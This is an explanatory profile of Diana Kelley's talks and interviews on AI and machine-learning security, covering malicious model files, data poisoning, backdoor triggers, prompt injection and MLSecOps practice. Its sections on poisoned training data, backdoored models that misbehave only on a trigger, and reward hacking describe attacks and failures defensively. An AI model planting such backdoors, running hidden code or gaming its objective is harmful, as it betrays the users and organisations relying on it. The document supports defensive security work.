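# Diana Kelley's talks, podcasts and interviews on AI security since 2023

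## Diana Kelley's roles and her public appearances on AI security

Diana Kelley is a cybersecurity executive who has given talks and interviews on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. She is the chief information security officer (CISO) of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and memory so that they can plan and act as well as answer questions. She was previously CISO of Protect AI, which specialised in securing machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. She most often discusses how models can fail or be attacked, the gap between security teams and data scientists, and the authority that companies give to agents.

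### Career

Kelley was a general manager at Symantec, the antivirus company, and global executive security advisor at IBM Security. At Microsoft she was cybersecurity field CTO, a chief technology officer who works mainly with customers. Her biography from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also lists posts at KPMG and the research firm Burton Group, two co-written books, and service on the programme committee of RSA Conference, a large industry gathering where she has often spoken.

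Kelley traces her interest in security to the 1990s, when somebody broke into a server she had set up as global manager at a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The server was meant to distribute software patches, and she had not understood how to secure it. She told the story to David Puner, the host of CyberArk's *Securing Data Amid the AI Gold Rush* (2023), and added that people at the time thought she was crazy for going into security.

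Her first professional work with AI was at IBM, on Watson for Cyber Security, which descended from the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. She recalled in Delinea's *The AI Revolution with Diana Kelley* (2023) that she worried at first about training it on everything on the internet, including bad security advice. Some colleagues expected Watson to sort the good advice from the bad by itself, but the team ended up choosing the training material.

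Kelley co-founded Cybrize before joining Protect AI. The Executive Women's Forum's *EWF 20th Annual Conference Program Book* lists her as both chief strategy officer and chief security officer of Cybrize. Protect AI (2023) announced her appointment on June 7 of that year. Palo Alto Networks later acquired Protect AI, according to Kyle Alspach's interview with her in CRN, *The AI Vs. Humans Debate Is The Wrong Question In Cybersecurity*. She moved to Noma in August 2025, shortly after it raised $100 million.

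A CISO is the executive responsible for an organisation's security. The job includes deciding which systems and data most need protection, setting rules for staff and suppliers, preparing for break-ins, and telling the board what risk remains. At a company that sells security products, the CISO often also speaks to customers and the public. Niv Braun, Noma's chief executive, called Kelley's post "customer-facing" in Digital IT News' *Noma Security Adds Proven Leaders to Executive Team*, and the company expected her to advise its customers.

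### How a machine learning system comes into use

In an article for the trade publication SC World, Kelley illustrates machine learning with fraud detection, and a bank's fraud model can also illustrate the whole lifecycle. The bank first gathers data on past card payments, each marked as honest or fraudulent. It then trains a model with a program that runs through these examples many times, adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions come close to the marks. Next, the bank deploys the model by placing the file of parameters on the computers that handle live payments. The model gives each new payment a fraud score, and staff watch for a fall in accuracy, because criminals change their habits. When accuracy falls, the bank gathers fresh data and trains the model again.

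Many companies skip most of the first two steps by taking a pre-trained model, which somebody else has already trained, and using it as it is or adapting it with a smaller amount of their own data. The best-known public source is Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Kelley described such models to Puner as "a really wonderful head start", since training a capable language model from scratch takes enormous quantities of text and computing power. But a company that downloads one also takes on data it never inspected and training it did not supervise, which is why much of her account of what can go wrong concerns outside models.

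MLOps is the set of practices and tools for building, deploying and maintaining machine learning models. MLSecOps, a term Kelley has done much to promote, means building security checks into every stage of that work.

### What her employers sell

Protect AI sold products for the problems that Kelley described in public. Its announcements for the April 2025 RSA Conference listed AI scanning, security for large language models and red teaming among its products (Protect AI, 2025). A model scanner checks a model file for hidden malicious code before a company loads it. Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. Automated red teaming sends many hostile inputs without a person writing each one. Protect AI offered model scanning and automated red teaming to users of Amazon's AI service Bedrock through its products Guardian and Recon.

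Protect AI promoted MLSecOps along with its tools. When it hired Kelley, it spoke of customers "adopting MLSecOps with Protect AI solutions". Daryan Dehghanpisheh, its president and co-founder, said one purpose of the expansion was to "educate the market on how to build a safer AI-powered world". Kelley's talks and podcasts suited that purpose.

Noma's business is closer to her later subject. In August 2025 Noma Security announced a product for securing AI agents, from those office staff build in Microsoft Copilot Studio to the coding agents programmers use. According to a copy of the release, the company's platform finds the AI systems a customer uses, checks their security settings, attacks them in tests and monitors them while they run.

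Soon after joining Noma, Kelley answered written questions from Jordyn Alger, managing editor of *Security* magazine. In the interview, printed in full in *Agentic AI* (Alger, 2025), she urged companies to inventory all the AI they use and to red-team pilot deployments. Noma sells help with both, so she has a commercial interest in the advice. That is a reason to look for evidence from people without such an interest, though it doesn't show that the advice is bad.

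The order of events also suggests that her views did not come from her job. In her third week at Protect AI, she told Puner that she had already made a LinkedIn Learning course on how ML systems fail. She also addressed agents in her talks before Noma hired her. Her solo session at RSA Conference 2025 was to include guidance on securing them, according to the abstract.

Several of the outlets have their own commercial interests. CyberArk sells identity security, which controls who can log in to what, and its podcast is part of its marketing. The cloud security company Wiz sponsored a 2026 online RSAC seminar in which Kelley took part. In the two long podcast transcripts from 2023, the hosts ask her to explain her views but seldom challenge them.

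### The appearances

Kelley has worked as a host as well as a guest. Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast* lists 52 episodes, with several presenters. She and Badar Ahmed interviewed Chris Van Pelt, co-founder and CISO of the ML tools company Weights & Biases, and she interviewed Caleb Sima, a former chief security officer of the trading firm Robinhood, in the podcast's *AI Beyond the Hype*. Adam Shostack, an authority on threat modelling, advertised his conversation with her in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *ML Sec Ops*. Her own series, The (Security) Balancing Act, ran on the webinar platform BrightTALK, and its 56th episode was *MLSecOps Explained* (2024). Guests supply most of the answers in all these programmes, so an episode on a topic is evidence of her interest in it and little more.

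Her guest appearances have mostly been on security podcasts. Tanya Janca, a former Microsoft colleague, interviewed her for the We Hack Purple Podcast in 2023, and she was a guest on Pwned's *The Next AI Episode* (2023) that August. In May 2025 she was asked seven sets of questions on the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), ranging from the definition of MLSecOps to agents with too many privileges. Metacast's *Protecting the Learning Machines* (2025) gives the episode's length as 31 minutes.

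Kelley spoke at the RSA Conference on May 6, 2024, and Class Central's *Building AI Security In* lists a 50-minute video of the talk on the conference's YouTube channel. In 2025 Protect AI announced that "CISO Diana Kelley and team" would present four official sessions at the same conference. Kelley was scheduled for two of them on Monday, April 28. She would give a solo talk, *Principles of GenAI Security*, in the morning and join an afternoon panel on shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. Her colleagues had the other two sessions, on the retrieval systems that feed documents to language models and on a scan of more than a million Hugging Face models. An advance notice is weaker evidence than a recording or a report, but Protect AI issued this one on the day of Kelley's sessions, which makes a late cancellation unlikely.

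Her 2026 appearance for RSAC, the organisation behind the conference, was on April 9, as one of four panelists in the online seminar *Agentic AI and the Challenges of Increased Autonomy Part 1* (RSAC, 2026). Limor Kessem of IBM's X-Force moderated. *Navigating the Shift to AI Agents* (Sanchez, 2026), a staff article from later that month, confirms that Kelley spoke.

Four other engagements are documented only by announcements. In August 2024, Rempe invited members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to a session with the same title as that year's RSA talk (*Diana Kelley at SECtember AI*, 2024). Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS, announced her for its AI summit in April 2026. SANS also has an abstract of a keynote by her on agents, but it gives no date or event name, so it may be for another occasion. AI Council published an abstract, *Agentic AI* (2026), and promised a video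 after the conference. HumanX's speaker listing for its September 2026 conference in Amsterdam, *Diana Kelley*, gives no talk title.

| Date | Venue | Kelley's role | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2023 | Trust Issues, CyberArk | Guest | Transcript |
| June 28, 2023 | 401 Access Denied, Delinea | Guest | Transcript |
| 2023 | We Hack Purple Podcast, episode 81 | Guest | Host's show notes |
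| Protect AI years | The MLSecOps Podcast | Host or co-host | Episode notes; transcripts of some episodes |
| May 6, 2024 | RSA Conference 2024 | Speaker | Abstract and video |
| May 22, 2024 | The (Security) Balancing Act, BrightTALK | Host | Abstract |
| 2024 | SECtember.ai | Announced speaker | Short abstract |
| April 28, 2025 | RSA Conference 2025 | Speaker and panelist | Two abstracts |
| May 12, 2025 | Cloud Security Podcast by Google | Guest | Show notes with questions only |
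| September 29, 2025 | *Security* magazine | Interviewee | Full written answers |
| April 9, 2026 | RSAC virtual seminar | Panelist | Abstract and a paraphrase |
| April 2026 | SANS AI summit | Announced speaker | Announcement; undated abstract |
| 2026 | AI Council | Announced speaker | Abstract |
| 2026 | Security or Else!, CRN | Guest | Article with quotations |
| September 22–24, 2026 | HumanX Europe | Announced speaker | Listing |

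Janca wrote her show notes largely as "we discussed", so a reader often cannot tell which of the two made a point. She mentions data scientists with "insecure juniper laptops all over the place", and concedes that this may be her own generalisation. The conversation was almost certainly about Jupyter notebooks, documents in which data scientists keep code, data and results together. Kelley had explained the security problem with them to Puner in some detail.

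The limitation of the long transcripts is their age. Both date from June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when Kelley was new at Protect AI and public discussion centred on chatbots. They are good evidence of her views on training data, inaccurate answers and pre-trained models. The fullest text on agents is the *Security* interview of September 2025, but written answers give a speaker and a press office time to polish. CRN's article quotes only a few sentences. Sanchez paraphrases Kelley's definition of an agent and misprints her employer as "Norma Security". The conference abstracts are more detailed on agents, but they advertise what a speaker intends to cover, and organisers may edit them.

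## What can go wrong in an AI model, and how she says to test for it

Kelley divides AI model failures into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintended ones, which come from poor design or incomplete testing. In the CyberArk interview of June 2023, her example of an intentional failure was data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model gives wrong answers. She had already taught the distinction in her LinkedIn Learning course.

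In the abstract of an earlier WomenTech Network talk, *Threat Modeling AI and ML for Resilience*, she proposed to work from "a published framework", probably *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by researchers from Microsoft and Harvard. The paper had already made the same division, and it also listed incomplete testing among the unintended failures.

The talk covered several failures by name. Two of them need an attacker. Perturbation means making small changes to an input so that the model misreads it, and model inversion means reconstructing private training data from a model's answers. The others arise in ordinary work:

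- Biased data misrepresents the people or events that the model will meet.
- Reward hacking happens when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
- Distributional shift is a change in the world after training, such as criminals adopting a new kind of fraud.
- An overfitted model has learned its examples too closely to cope with new ones, and an underfitted model has learned too little from them.

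In Kelley's best-known example, researchers put tape on a stop sign to imitate graffiti, and a vision system of the kind used in self-driving cars failed to recognise it. She told Puner that people easily recognise such signs because they expect a red octagon at a junction and fill in whatever the weather and stickers have hidden. The example fits both sides of her division, since a saboteur could place the tape, but sun, rain and vandals also alter signs. A carmaker has to test for altered signs in either case, though a saboteur will look for a pattern of tape that the testers missed.

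She told Delinea's Joseph Carson that facial recognition had been most accurate for light-skinned men and much less accurate for dark-skinned women, which is well established. She also said that models "drift towards bias over time", which is too general. A model whose parameters stay fixed doesn't change after deployment, though its accuracy can fall if it is used on different people or in different conditions. A model can also become more biased if its owner retrains it on skewed data.

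### Answers that the user cannot check

When a chatbot states something false, most people in the field call it a hallucination. Kelley dislikes the word because it makes the algorithm sound "a little bit" sentient, and she prefers to call the answer inaccurate. Her term is less exact, since it also covers errors such as a misread stop sign, while "hallucination" refers to fluent, invented detail. She has not always avoided the word herself, and listed "cascading hallucinations" among the risks of agents in her 2025 *Security* interview.

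In 2023, Kelley said that people who need a fully accurate answer shouldn't ask a chatbot a question whose answer they don't know, because they can't tell if it makes a mistake. A search engine offers several pages to compare, while a chatbot gives a single, confident answer. She mentioned a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for a court filing that cited nonexistent cases.

She also told Carson about her father, a theoretical physicist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory who she said discovered the theory of self-focusing in optics. When she asked ChatGPT who had discovered it, it named a Russian her father had never heard of. She told the chatbot it was wrong, but her father hesitated and wondered whether someone behind the Iron Curtain had reached the same result at the same time. Kelley presented this as an example of an expert doubting his own work because a machine sounded sure. But the Soviet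 physicist Gurgen Askaryan did publish a prediction of self-focusing in 1962. Kelley didn't say which name ChatGPT gave, so the answer may have been invented or partly right. If it was partly right, the story supports her rule even more strongly, because neither she nor her father could tell.

Taken literally, the rule is stricter than it needs to be. The lawyer only had to look up the cases before filing, not know them beforehand. A programmer can likewise test a suggested fix without already knowing how to write it. The user only needs to be able and willing to check the answer, and checking has become easier since 2023 because chatbots now often search the web and link to their sources.

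### A downloaded model that runs hidden code

Kelley warned Puner that some pre-trained models have "Trojan horses embedded in them", which can let an attacker see a company's data. In *A CISO's perspective on how to understand and address AI risk*, a January 2024 article for SC Media, she wrote that models can execute code and often run with high privilege. Yet few companies scan them, she wrote, while most would scan a PDF that arrived by email. In May 2024 she told Silicon Republic, in *The role of cybersecurity in AI system development*, that attackers were "already hiding malicious operators in models". An operator is one step in a model's stored calculation, and some file formats allow steps that read or write files on the user's computer.

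Kelley's statement that models can execute code is true of particular file formats. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to share models, holds instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and an attacker can add their own instructions. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a short description of them. A company can therefore remove much of the risk by refusing formats that can execute code.

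Suppose a data scientist at a bank wants a model to sort customers' messages by topic. She downloads a free one from a public site and opens it in her notebook. The loading program follows the instructions in the file, including one that an attacker added to start hidden code. The model still sorts messages well, so she has no reason to be suspicious. The hidden code has the same access as her account, so it can read the customer messages she was going to use, along with any passwords saved in her notebook, and send them to the attacker.

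Kelley named five controls to Puner, which would act at different points in this case. One involves an API, the interface through which other programs send queries to a deployed model. Another involves a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's account of how a supplier protects its customers' data.

| Control | Where it would act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Before the download, when the team looks up who made the model and from what data | A malicious file published from a trusted account that somebody has stolen |
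| Least privilege | Once the code is running, by limiting what the data scientist's account can reach | Anything she needs for her work |
| Keeping production data out of training and testing | Once the code is running, because her machine holds no live customer records | Projects that have to learn from real records |
| Restricted API access | After deployment, by limiting who can query the model | The hidden code, which ran long before |
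| SOC 2 report and questions about the supplier's ML lifecycle | Before a purchase | A free model from a stranger, who has no report to show |

Only the provenance check might keep this file out. If the file gets in, least privilege helps most, and it works even if nobody has recognised the attack. Kelley offered the rule about production data "with some caveats". The rule needs them because a fraud model, for example, must learn from real payments. Invented ones would not contain the tricks that criminals use. A bank can still remove names and account numbers first, although Kelley warned that outsiders can often work out who someone is from scattered details.

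Restricting API access also protects against other attacks, such as the model inversion she discussed in her earlier talk, which takes a large number of queries. She thought a model sometimes has to be open to the whole world, but "a lot of times no".

Kelley acknowledged in the interview that SOC 2 "hasn't caught up fully yet", and she expected it to cover the ML lifecycle in future. Until then, she advised customers to ask suppliers directly how they secure their ML development. She also thought established suppliers were safer than an unknown chatbot company a couple of weeks old, though she did not suggest that a famous name removes the risk. As Noma's CISO, she still recommends asking for the latest SOC 2 Type 2 report, which covers how a supplier's controls worked over a period of months. In CIO Influence's *Interview with Diana Kelley*, she also recommends checking a supplier's public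 "trust" page to see which controls are running and which other firms process the data.

Her later articles fill the most obvious gap in the 2023 list. The SC Media article adds scanning and sandboxing. Sandboxing means opening an untrusted file on an isolated machine where there is nothing for hidden code to steal. Her 2025 Help Net Security article, *A CISO’s guide to securing AI models*, adds digital signatures. A signature proves that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher was honest.

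It is unclear how common malicious files are. Kelley gave no figure for her statement that few companies scan models. She cited research by the software company Synopsys, which found open-source components in more than 80% of data and AI workloads, but that figure includes ordinary code libraries as well as models. Protect AI advertised that its scan of Hugging Face had found "significant vulnerabilities", but the company sold a scanner, and a file that can run code was not necessarily built to do harm.

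ReversingLabs, a security company with no connection to Kelley's employers, provided better evidence that the attack is real in February 2025. Its researchers found two models on Hugging Face that opened a connection to an attacker's computer when a user loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either. The case confirms her warning and shows that a scan can miss a malicious model, although two models among more than a million are very few, and ReversingLabs also sells scanning.

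### Poisoned data

A model can also be dangerous when its file contains no hidden code. If a criminal can change a bank's payment records, he can mark some of his own frauds as honest, and the bank will train its model to let similar payments through. The resulting file looks normal because it holds the same kinds of numbers as a sound model, with slightly different values. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, training the model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, so that it passes every ordinary test.

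Kelley's defence is again least privilege and provenance. She told Puner that companies should ask who can see the data and, separately, who can change it. In LinuxInsider's *How To Secure AI With MLSecOps* (December 2024), she compared corrupted training data to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an IT management product used by governments and large companies. She recommended an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's models, training data, software and licences that records where each came from.

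Such controls suit a bank's own records better than the text used to train a large language model, much of which comes from the open web, where anybody can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of poisoned documents. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

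The result makes Kelley's concern more serious than she had evidence for in 2023. It is also a reason not to rely on inspection, because someone checking a random sample from millions of documents would almost certainly miss 250 bad ones. But gibberish is a crude effect, and the researchers did not establish whether so few documents could plant a more harmful behaviour or would suffice for much larger models.

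### Code that hides its origin

AI models can also introduce faults into other software, and Kelley and Janca discussed one way this can happen on the We Hack Purple Podcast in 2023. When researchers find a flaw in a code library, they publish a numbered notice called a CVE. Companies run tools that check the names of the libraries in their products against these notices and alert them to any match. If a programmer asks a language model for code and it reproduces the flawed part of a library without naming the library, the tool has no name to check and can't warn the company that the flaw is in its product.

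The idea may have been Janca's. The two also pointed out that the copied code may carry a licence, and that the programmer can break its terms without knowing it exists. The inventory that Kelley later recommended would not help much with either problem, since nobody can list a component they haven't recognised. A tool that compares the code with known libraries is more likely to help, unless the model or the programmer has rewritten the code heavily.

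### Threat modelling and scanning

Kelley's first recommendation is threat modelling, which means working out how a system could be misused or fail before there is anything to test. As she described it to Puner, a team decides what the system must do and whether it has to be accurate or protect private information. The team then studies the design and how the system will run, and lists how people could use or misuse it and how it could fail. For the bank's message sorter, the team would ask what happens if the downloaded file is malicious, and would decide to open it on an isolated machine. Threat modelling can help a team find a missing safeguard while it is still easy to add. It cannot show whether a particular file is safe, and it depends on the team thinking of the right dangers. Kelley told Silicon Republic that many organisations don't know where to start, and that she was excited about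 AI assistants that could make a first attempt.

In episode 224 of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), the hosts asked Kelley how to adapt vulnerability scanning, SAST and DAST to machine learning models, and added, "Can we?" Vulnerability scanning looks for known flaws in installed software. SAST (static application security testing) checks a program's source code for dangerous patterns. DAST (dynamic application security testing) sends hostile inputs to a running program and watches for signs of a break-in. The hosts also asked what outside assessors can contribute, particularly on the provenance of data, and how a company can keep security logs of an AI system without collecting private information. Kelley's answers are available only in the recording.

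All three kinds of tool remain useful for the software around a model. Kelley's SC Media article mentions flaws in MLflow, a popular program for managing ML projects, that could have let an attacker take over a whole system. Those were ordinary software flaws that could be fixed in the ordinary way. But AI Sweden's *Understanding AI security* explains that the weaknesses of machine learning often lie in the data, the training or the mathematics of the model, where a source-code tool has no code to scan. The line of code that gets a score from a fraud model is the same whether or not the model has been poisoned. The difference is spread over millions of parameters (also called weights), none of which means anything alone. DAST runs the system, but it looks for crashes and leaked files, and a poisoned model that approves a fraudulent payment returns a normal answer.

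The hosts' reading list included a news report that ChatGPT had disclosed sensitive data when a user told it to repeat one word forever, a flaw nobody would have found by reading source code.

A model scanner could catch the hidden code in the bank's download, but it can't determine how the model will behave. Palo Alto Networks' *Solving the AI Black Box Problem with Prisma AIRS 2.0* separates checking a model's integrity from testing its behavior in use, for which the company recommends red teaming. Palo Alto Networks sells both, but the distinction is still valid.

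### Red teaming

Kelley has said little publicly about AI red teaming, though both Protect AI and Noma sold it. Her clearest remark is one sentence in the *Security* interview, where she recommends "pilot deployments with red-team testing, ongoing monitoring, and clear escalation paths" to find weaknesses early. Her LinuxInsider article recommends stress testing and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so it learns to resist them. The Help Net Security article calls for extensive testing before release but doesn't mention red teams, and neither abstract for her RSA Conference 2025 sessions mentions them.

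Kelley's colleagues usually covered AI red teaming. Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati, two of Protect AI's threat researchers, gave the company's talk on AI red teams at RSA Conference 2024. On Protect AI's podcast, they also interviewed the writer of a handbook on attacking ML systems. Ruchir Patwa wrote the article on red teaming that Protect AI republished in March 2025. At least three more podcast episodes covered the subject, with Donato Capitella, Brian Pendleton and Robbe Van Roey as guests, but the episode notes don't name the interviewers.

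Kelley's one sentence of advice is sound but limited. Red teaming can find faults that scanners miss because the testers use the system as an attacker would and judge what it does. They might discover that a customer-service chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document, an attack called prompt injection, which testing the model alone might not reveal. Capitella argues, according to The MLSecOps Podcast's *Unpacking Generative AI Red Teaming and Practical Security Solutions*, that vulnerabilities depend on how a language model interacts with users, tools and documents. Kelley's preference for testing pilot deployments fits that argument, since a pilot is already connected to real documents and tools.

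The results are only as good as the choice of what to attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red teaming with the older practice of red teaming in cybersecurity, where testers start from a realistic threat model and imitate particular adversaries to find the most dangerous flaws. It proposes merging the two kinds of team. Kelley likewise advises threat modelling before testing, because a team that has written down who might attack the bank, and what they would want, knows which attacks to try first.

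A successful attack proves that a language model has a weakness, but even a hundred failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it is secure, because the model accepts an almost unlimited variety of inputs and may answer the same one differently on another day. Backdoors are the hardest to test for, because testers would have to guess a trigger that only the attacker knows. Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* refers listeners to the company's account of red teaming 100 generative AI products, which concludes that securing such systems is never complete. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI red-teaming company Mindgard, similarly told Security Magazine that the goal is to understand how these systems fail and keep the failures "within acceptable bounds".

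Red teaming can still make a model more resilient. *GPT-Red*, a 2026 IBM podcast episode, credits an internal OpenAI red-teaming tool of the same name with helping to make GPT-5.6 Sol more resilient than the company's earlier models. A more resilient model can still be vulnerable to attacks that the tool never tried.

Kelley relies on monitoring the model after release to catch faults that testing misses. In the Help Net Security article, she recommends limiting how many requests each user can send, looking for unusual patterns in those requests, and automatically withdrawing a model that starts to behave dangerously. She expects monitoring to catch attackers who manipulate inputs. It should work against somebody who sends thousands of trial queries to the bank's fraud model, but it would do little for a car that misreads one altered stop sign, because the car may crash before anyone notices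 a problem.

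## Security teams and data scientists: the skills gap and the case for MLSecOps

Kelley argues that many AI risks go unmanaged because the people who could manage them work separately. Data scientists use tools that security teams don't monitor, and security staff seldom know how data scientists build a model. In *MLSecOps*, a January 2025 column for SC Media, Kelley wrote that security, IT and ML teams in many organisations "operate in silos".

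### Notebooks that nobody scans

Kelley's example in the 2023 CyberArk interview was the Jupyter notebook. A data scientist types code into a notebook's cells and runs it, and the results appear under each cell. Saving the notebook normally saves the results too. Suppose the bank's data scientist loads a file of card payments and displays the first twenty rows to check them. Her notebook now contains those customers' details, and a colleague who receives it by email can read them without access to the bank's database. If she typed the database password into a cell, the colleague has that as well.

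Kelley compared the notebook to an IDE, the program software developers use to write code. She asked what was scanning notebooks for personal data, passwords and API keys, and answered, "We're not scanning for that at this point."

That was too sweeping even in 2023. Many software teams already ran scanners over the shared repositories where programmers submit code, and these could find a password in a notebook submitted there. They missed the many notebooks that never leave a laptop or a cloud workspace. Scanners made for notebooks also existed, including NB Defense, a free tool from Protect AI that is among the links Janca published with *Episode 81 with Diana Kelley*. So companies could have scanned their notebooks, and the question is why they didn't.

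One possible reason is that nobody thought it was their job. In her notes for the We Hack Purple Podcast, Janca wrote that many CISOs were "pretending" that data science was outside their domain, and that she and Kelley both disagreed with them. This is only the impression of two experienced people, but they give a good reason for disagreeing, which is that data scientists hold some of an organisation's most valuable data. A bank, for example, has to gather many payment records to train a fraud model, so a thief who breaks into that project may get more than from most other systems.

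### How large the skills gap is

One of Kelley's guests made the bluntest remarks about security teams' skills. Shortly before RSA Conference 2025, she hosted the consultant David Linthicum and Jennifer Raiford, CISO of Globe-Sec Advisory, on the 65th episode of The (Security) Balancing Act. According to the transcript Horrigan published in *AI security*, Linthicum said that rank-and-file security people understand encryption and identity management but "kind of have no clue" about security inside an AI application. When Kelley asked what a company should do in the next month, he answered "training, training, training" and recommended outside experts. Kelley agreed and added that they could also help a company understand the real cost of its AI projects.

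Two industry bodies describe a similar gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) says that most IT professionals "have never encountered" the threats to ML systems, but the passage cites no survey to support this. *Jack of More Trades* (2024), an article from ISC2, a professional association for security staff, also says that most people in security operations have little or no in-depth knowledge of ML.

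The ISC2 article reports a poll from the association's October 2024 congress. Natalia Semenova, an AI security architect at Nvidia, gave an introductory talk on MLSecOps and asked the audience whether their companies had adopted it. Only 14% said yes, and almost half said they had no plans to. The poll is weak evidence of a skills gap because it asked about adoption rather than knowledge. It is also two years old, and the audience had chosen to attend a beginners' session. Some of them may work for companies that build no models and so have little need of MLSecOps.

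Kelley has tried to fill the skills gap by teaching. Her LinkedIn Learning course *Introduction to MLSecOps* has a chapter called "The MLSecOps Dream Team" on who should own the work and how to get security and ML staff to cooperate. Protect AI (2024) released another of her courses for free that September. Its 20 videos take about an hour to watch in total, and students can earn a certificate.

A data scientist and a security analyst can learn some common vocabulary in an hour. ISC2's article suggests that security staff can become comfortable with the basics in a few days or weeks, and Semenova outlined six months of study for those who wanted to know the main frameworks and standards in depth.

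### From DevSecOps to MLSecOps

Kelley's remedy borrows from ordinary software development. DevOps combines writing software with running it, largely through automation. When a programmer submits a change, a server builds the program, tests it and, if the tests pass, prepares it for release. DevSecOps adds security checks to the same sequence. The server also looks for passwords in the code and for libraries with known flaws, and it can block the release if it finds any. The programmer learns of the problem within minutes, while it is still easy to fix.

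MLSecOps applies this approach to machine learning, and it was the subject of Kelley's RSA Conference 2024 session, *Building AI Security In: MLSecOps in Practice*. According to the abstract that Protect AI published, she would begin by distinguishing real from perceived risks in AI, so that the audience could focus on the most important problems. She would then explain where MLOps and DevOps overlap and differ, and show how and where to add security to an ML pipeline, the series of steps that turns data into a working model. The abstract doesn't list the risks she thought exaggerated or the differences between MLOps and DevOps.

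Her column of the following January makes the same comparison in more detail. MLOps resembles DevOps, she wrote, in its emphasis on automation and continuous integration, which means testing each change as soon as someone makes it. The main difference is that developers retrain models on new data, which gives attackers a chance to corrupt the result. She had described the stages of a secure ML lifecycle to Puner in 2023, and a DevSecOps team would recognize most of the controls at each stage.

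| Stage | What carries over from DevSecOps | What differs for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Deciding what the system must do and how somebody could misuse it | The team also has to decide how accurate the model must be |
| Data | Limiting who can see and change records | A false record can change the model's behaviour as surely as a bad line of code |
| Training | Scanning code and keeping test systems apart from live ones | Much of the work happens in notebooks, and it produces a file of numbers that nobody can review line by line |
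| Deployment | Restricting access to the API | The model file may itself contain hidden code, so it needs its own scan |
| Use | Monitoring the system for attacks | The model can give wrong answers without any attack, so users must know which answers to check |

Kelley exaggerated when she wrote in the column that ML models are "constantly retrained". A bank may retrain its fraud model every few months, and many models never change after release. But she is right that retraining creates a problem for DevSecOps, where automatic checks usually start when a programmer changes code. If the bank retrains its model on new payments, the model can behave differently even if the code stays the same. A pipeline triggered only by code changes would not check the new model.

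The bank therefore needs checks that start when the data changes. It could record which payments went into the new model and who could edit them. It could then run the old and new models on the same past payments, including known frauds, and have a person investigate if the new one misses frauds that the old one caught. Most of this is familiar to data scientists, who compare models all the time. The security team contributes by asking whether somebody could have caused the difference on purpose.

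When Kelley and Badar Ahmed interviewed Chris Van Pelt for The MLSecOps Podcast's *MLSecOps Culture* (2024), they discussed this kind of record-keeping, which data scientists call lineage, and how to build a culture of security and share knowledge across teams. Van Pelt's company, Weights & Biases, sells tools that record which data and settings produced which model. Data scientists want these records because without them they can't reproduce a good result or explain a bad one, and security teams can use them to trace poisoned data. That probably makes lineage an easier place to start cooperating than notebook scanning, which gives data scientists extra work and little in return.

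In her column, Kelley recommends that CISOs first audit the security of their company's AI and ML, then set controls for data, model development and deployment, and keep training staff as threats change. She also told Silicon Republic that security teams should "lean into" AI by writing policies for its adoption and teaching colleagues to use it responsibly. This is sensible, since data scientists are more likely to show their notebooks to a team that helps them than to one that mainly forbids things.

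However, her talks on MLSecOps have mostly reached security teams rather than data scientists. RSA Conference is a security event, and so was SECtember.ai, where Rempe advertised the same talk as a way to build on "DevSecOps foundations". Kelley gave a 45-minute version of the argument, "Protect AI with MLSecOps", at O'Reilly's *Security Superstream*, an online event about DevSecOps. O'Reilly invited developers as well as security staff, but a data scientist who has never heard of DevSecOps is unlikely to sign up. She also compared MLSecOps with DevOps in Claroty's *Diana Kelley on Protecting the AI Lifecycle*, a security podcast. The courses are more likely to reach data scientists, since Protect AI designed its own for AI developers and users too.

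### Is MLSecOps a new name for old practice?

The name "MLSecOps" confuses even specialists. SecOps, or security operations, usually means watching for attacks and responding to them. In May 2025, the hosts of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google asked Kelley whether MLSecOps was DevSecOps with "Dev" replaced by "ML", and added, "This has nothing to do with SecOps, right?" In her column, Kelley expands the term as "Machine Learning Security Operations", which suggests a connection to SecOps, although most of the work she describes happens before there is an attack to respond to.

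Some security professionals doubt that MLSecOps involves much that is new. ISC2's article lists its components, such as access management, threat modelling, digital signing and limits on how many requests a user can send, and says that "nothing is a surprise". It concludes that MLSecOps is "precisely the same" as SecOps with different technology. Caleb Sima, whom Kelley interviewed for The MLSecOps Podcast in October 2024, discussed a related point in SC Media's *AI & Hype & Security (Oh My!) & Hacking AI Bias*. The summary of that interview begins, "A lot of AI security has nothing to do with AI", and gives privacy, access controls and identity as examples. It also lists problems specific to AI, including prompt injection.

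One of Kelley's own examples supports the sceptics. When Protect AI launched its free course, she warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray, a popular program for spreading ML work across many computers, and that the attack had affected thousands of companies and servers. The flaw was that Ray let anyone who could reach it over the network submit a job without a password. Its developers had intended it for closed networks, but some users had left it open to the internet. Any competent security team would have recognised that mistake if it had known the data scientists were running Ray. The case is good evidence that the two groups need to talk to each other, but not that they need a new discipline.

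Kelley would accept part of the objection. She told Puner that security teams have "a leg up" because they already understand secure software development, and that this knowledge transfers to AI even though the lifecycle differs. In her column, she in effect answered the rest by arguing that attacks such as model tampering and prompt injection introduce risks that traditional methods "can't fully address".

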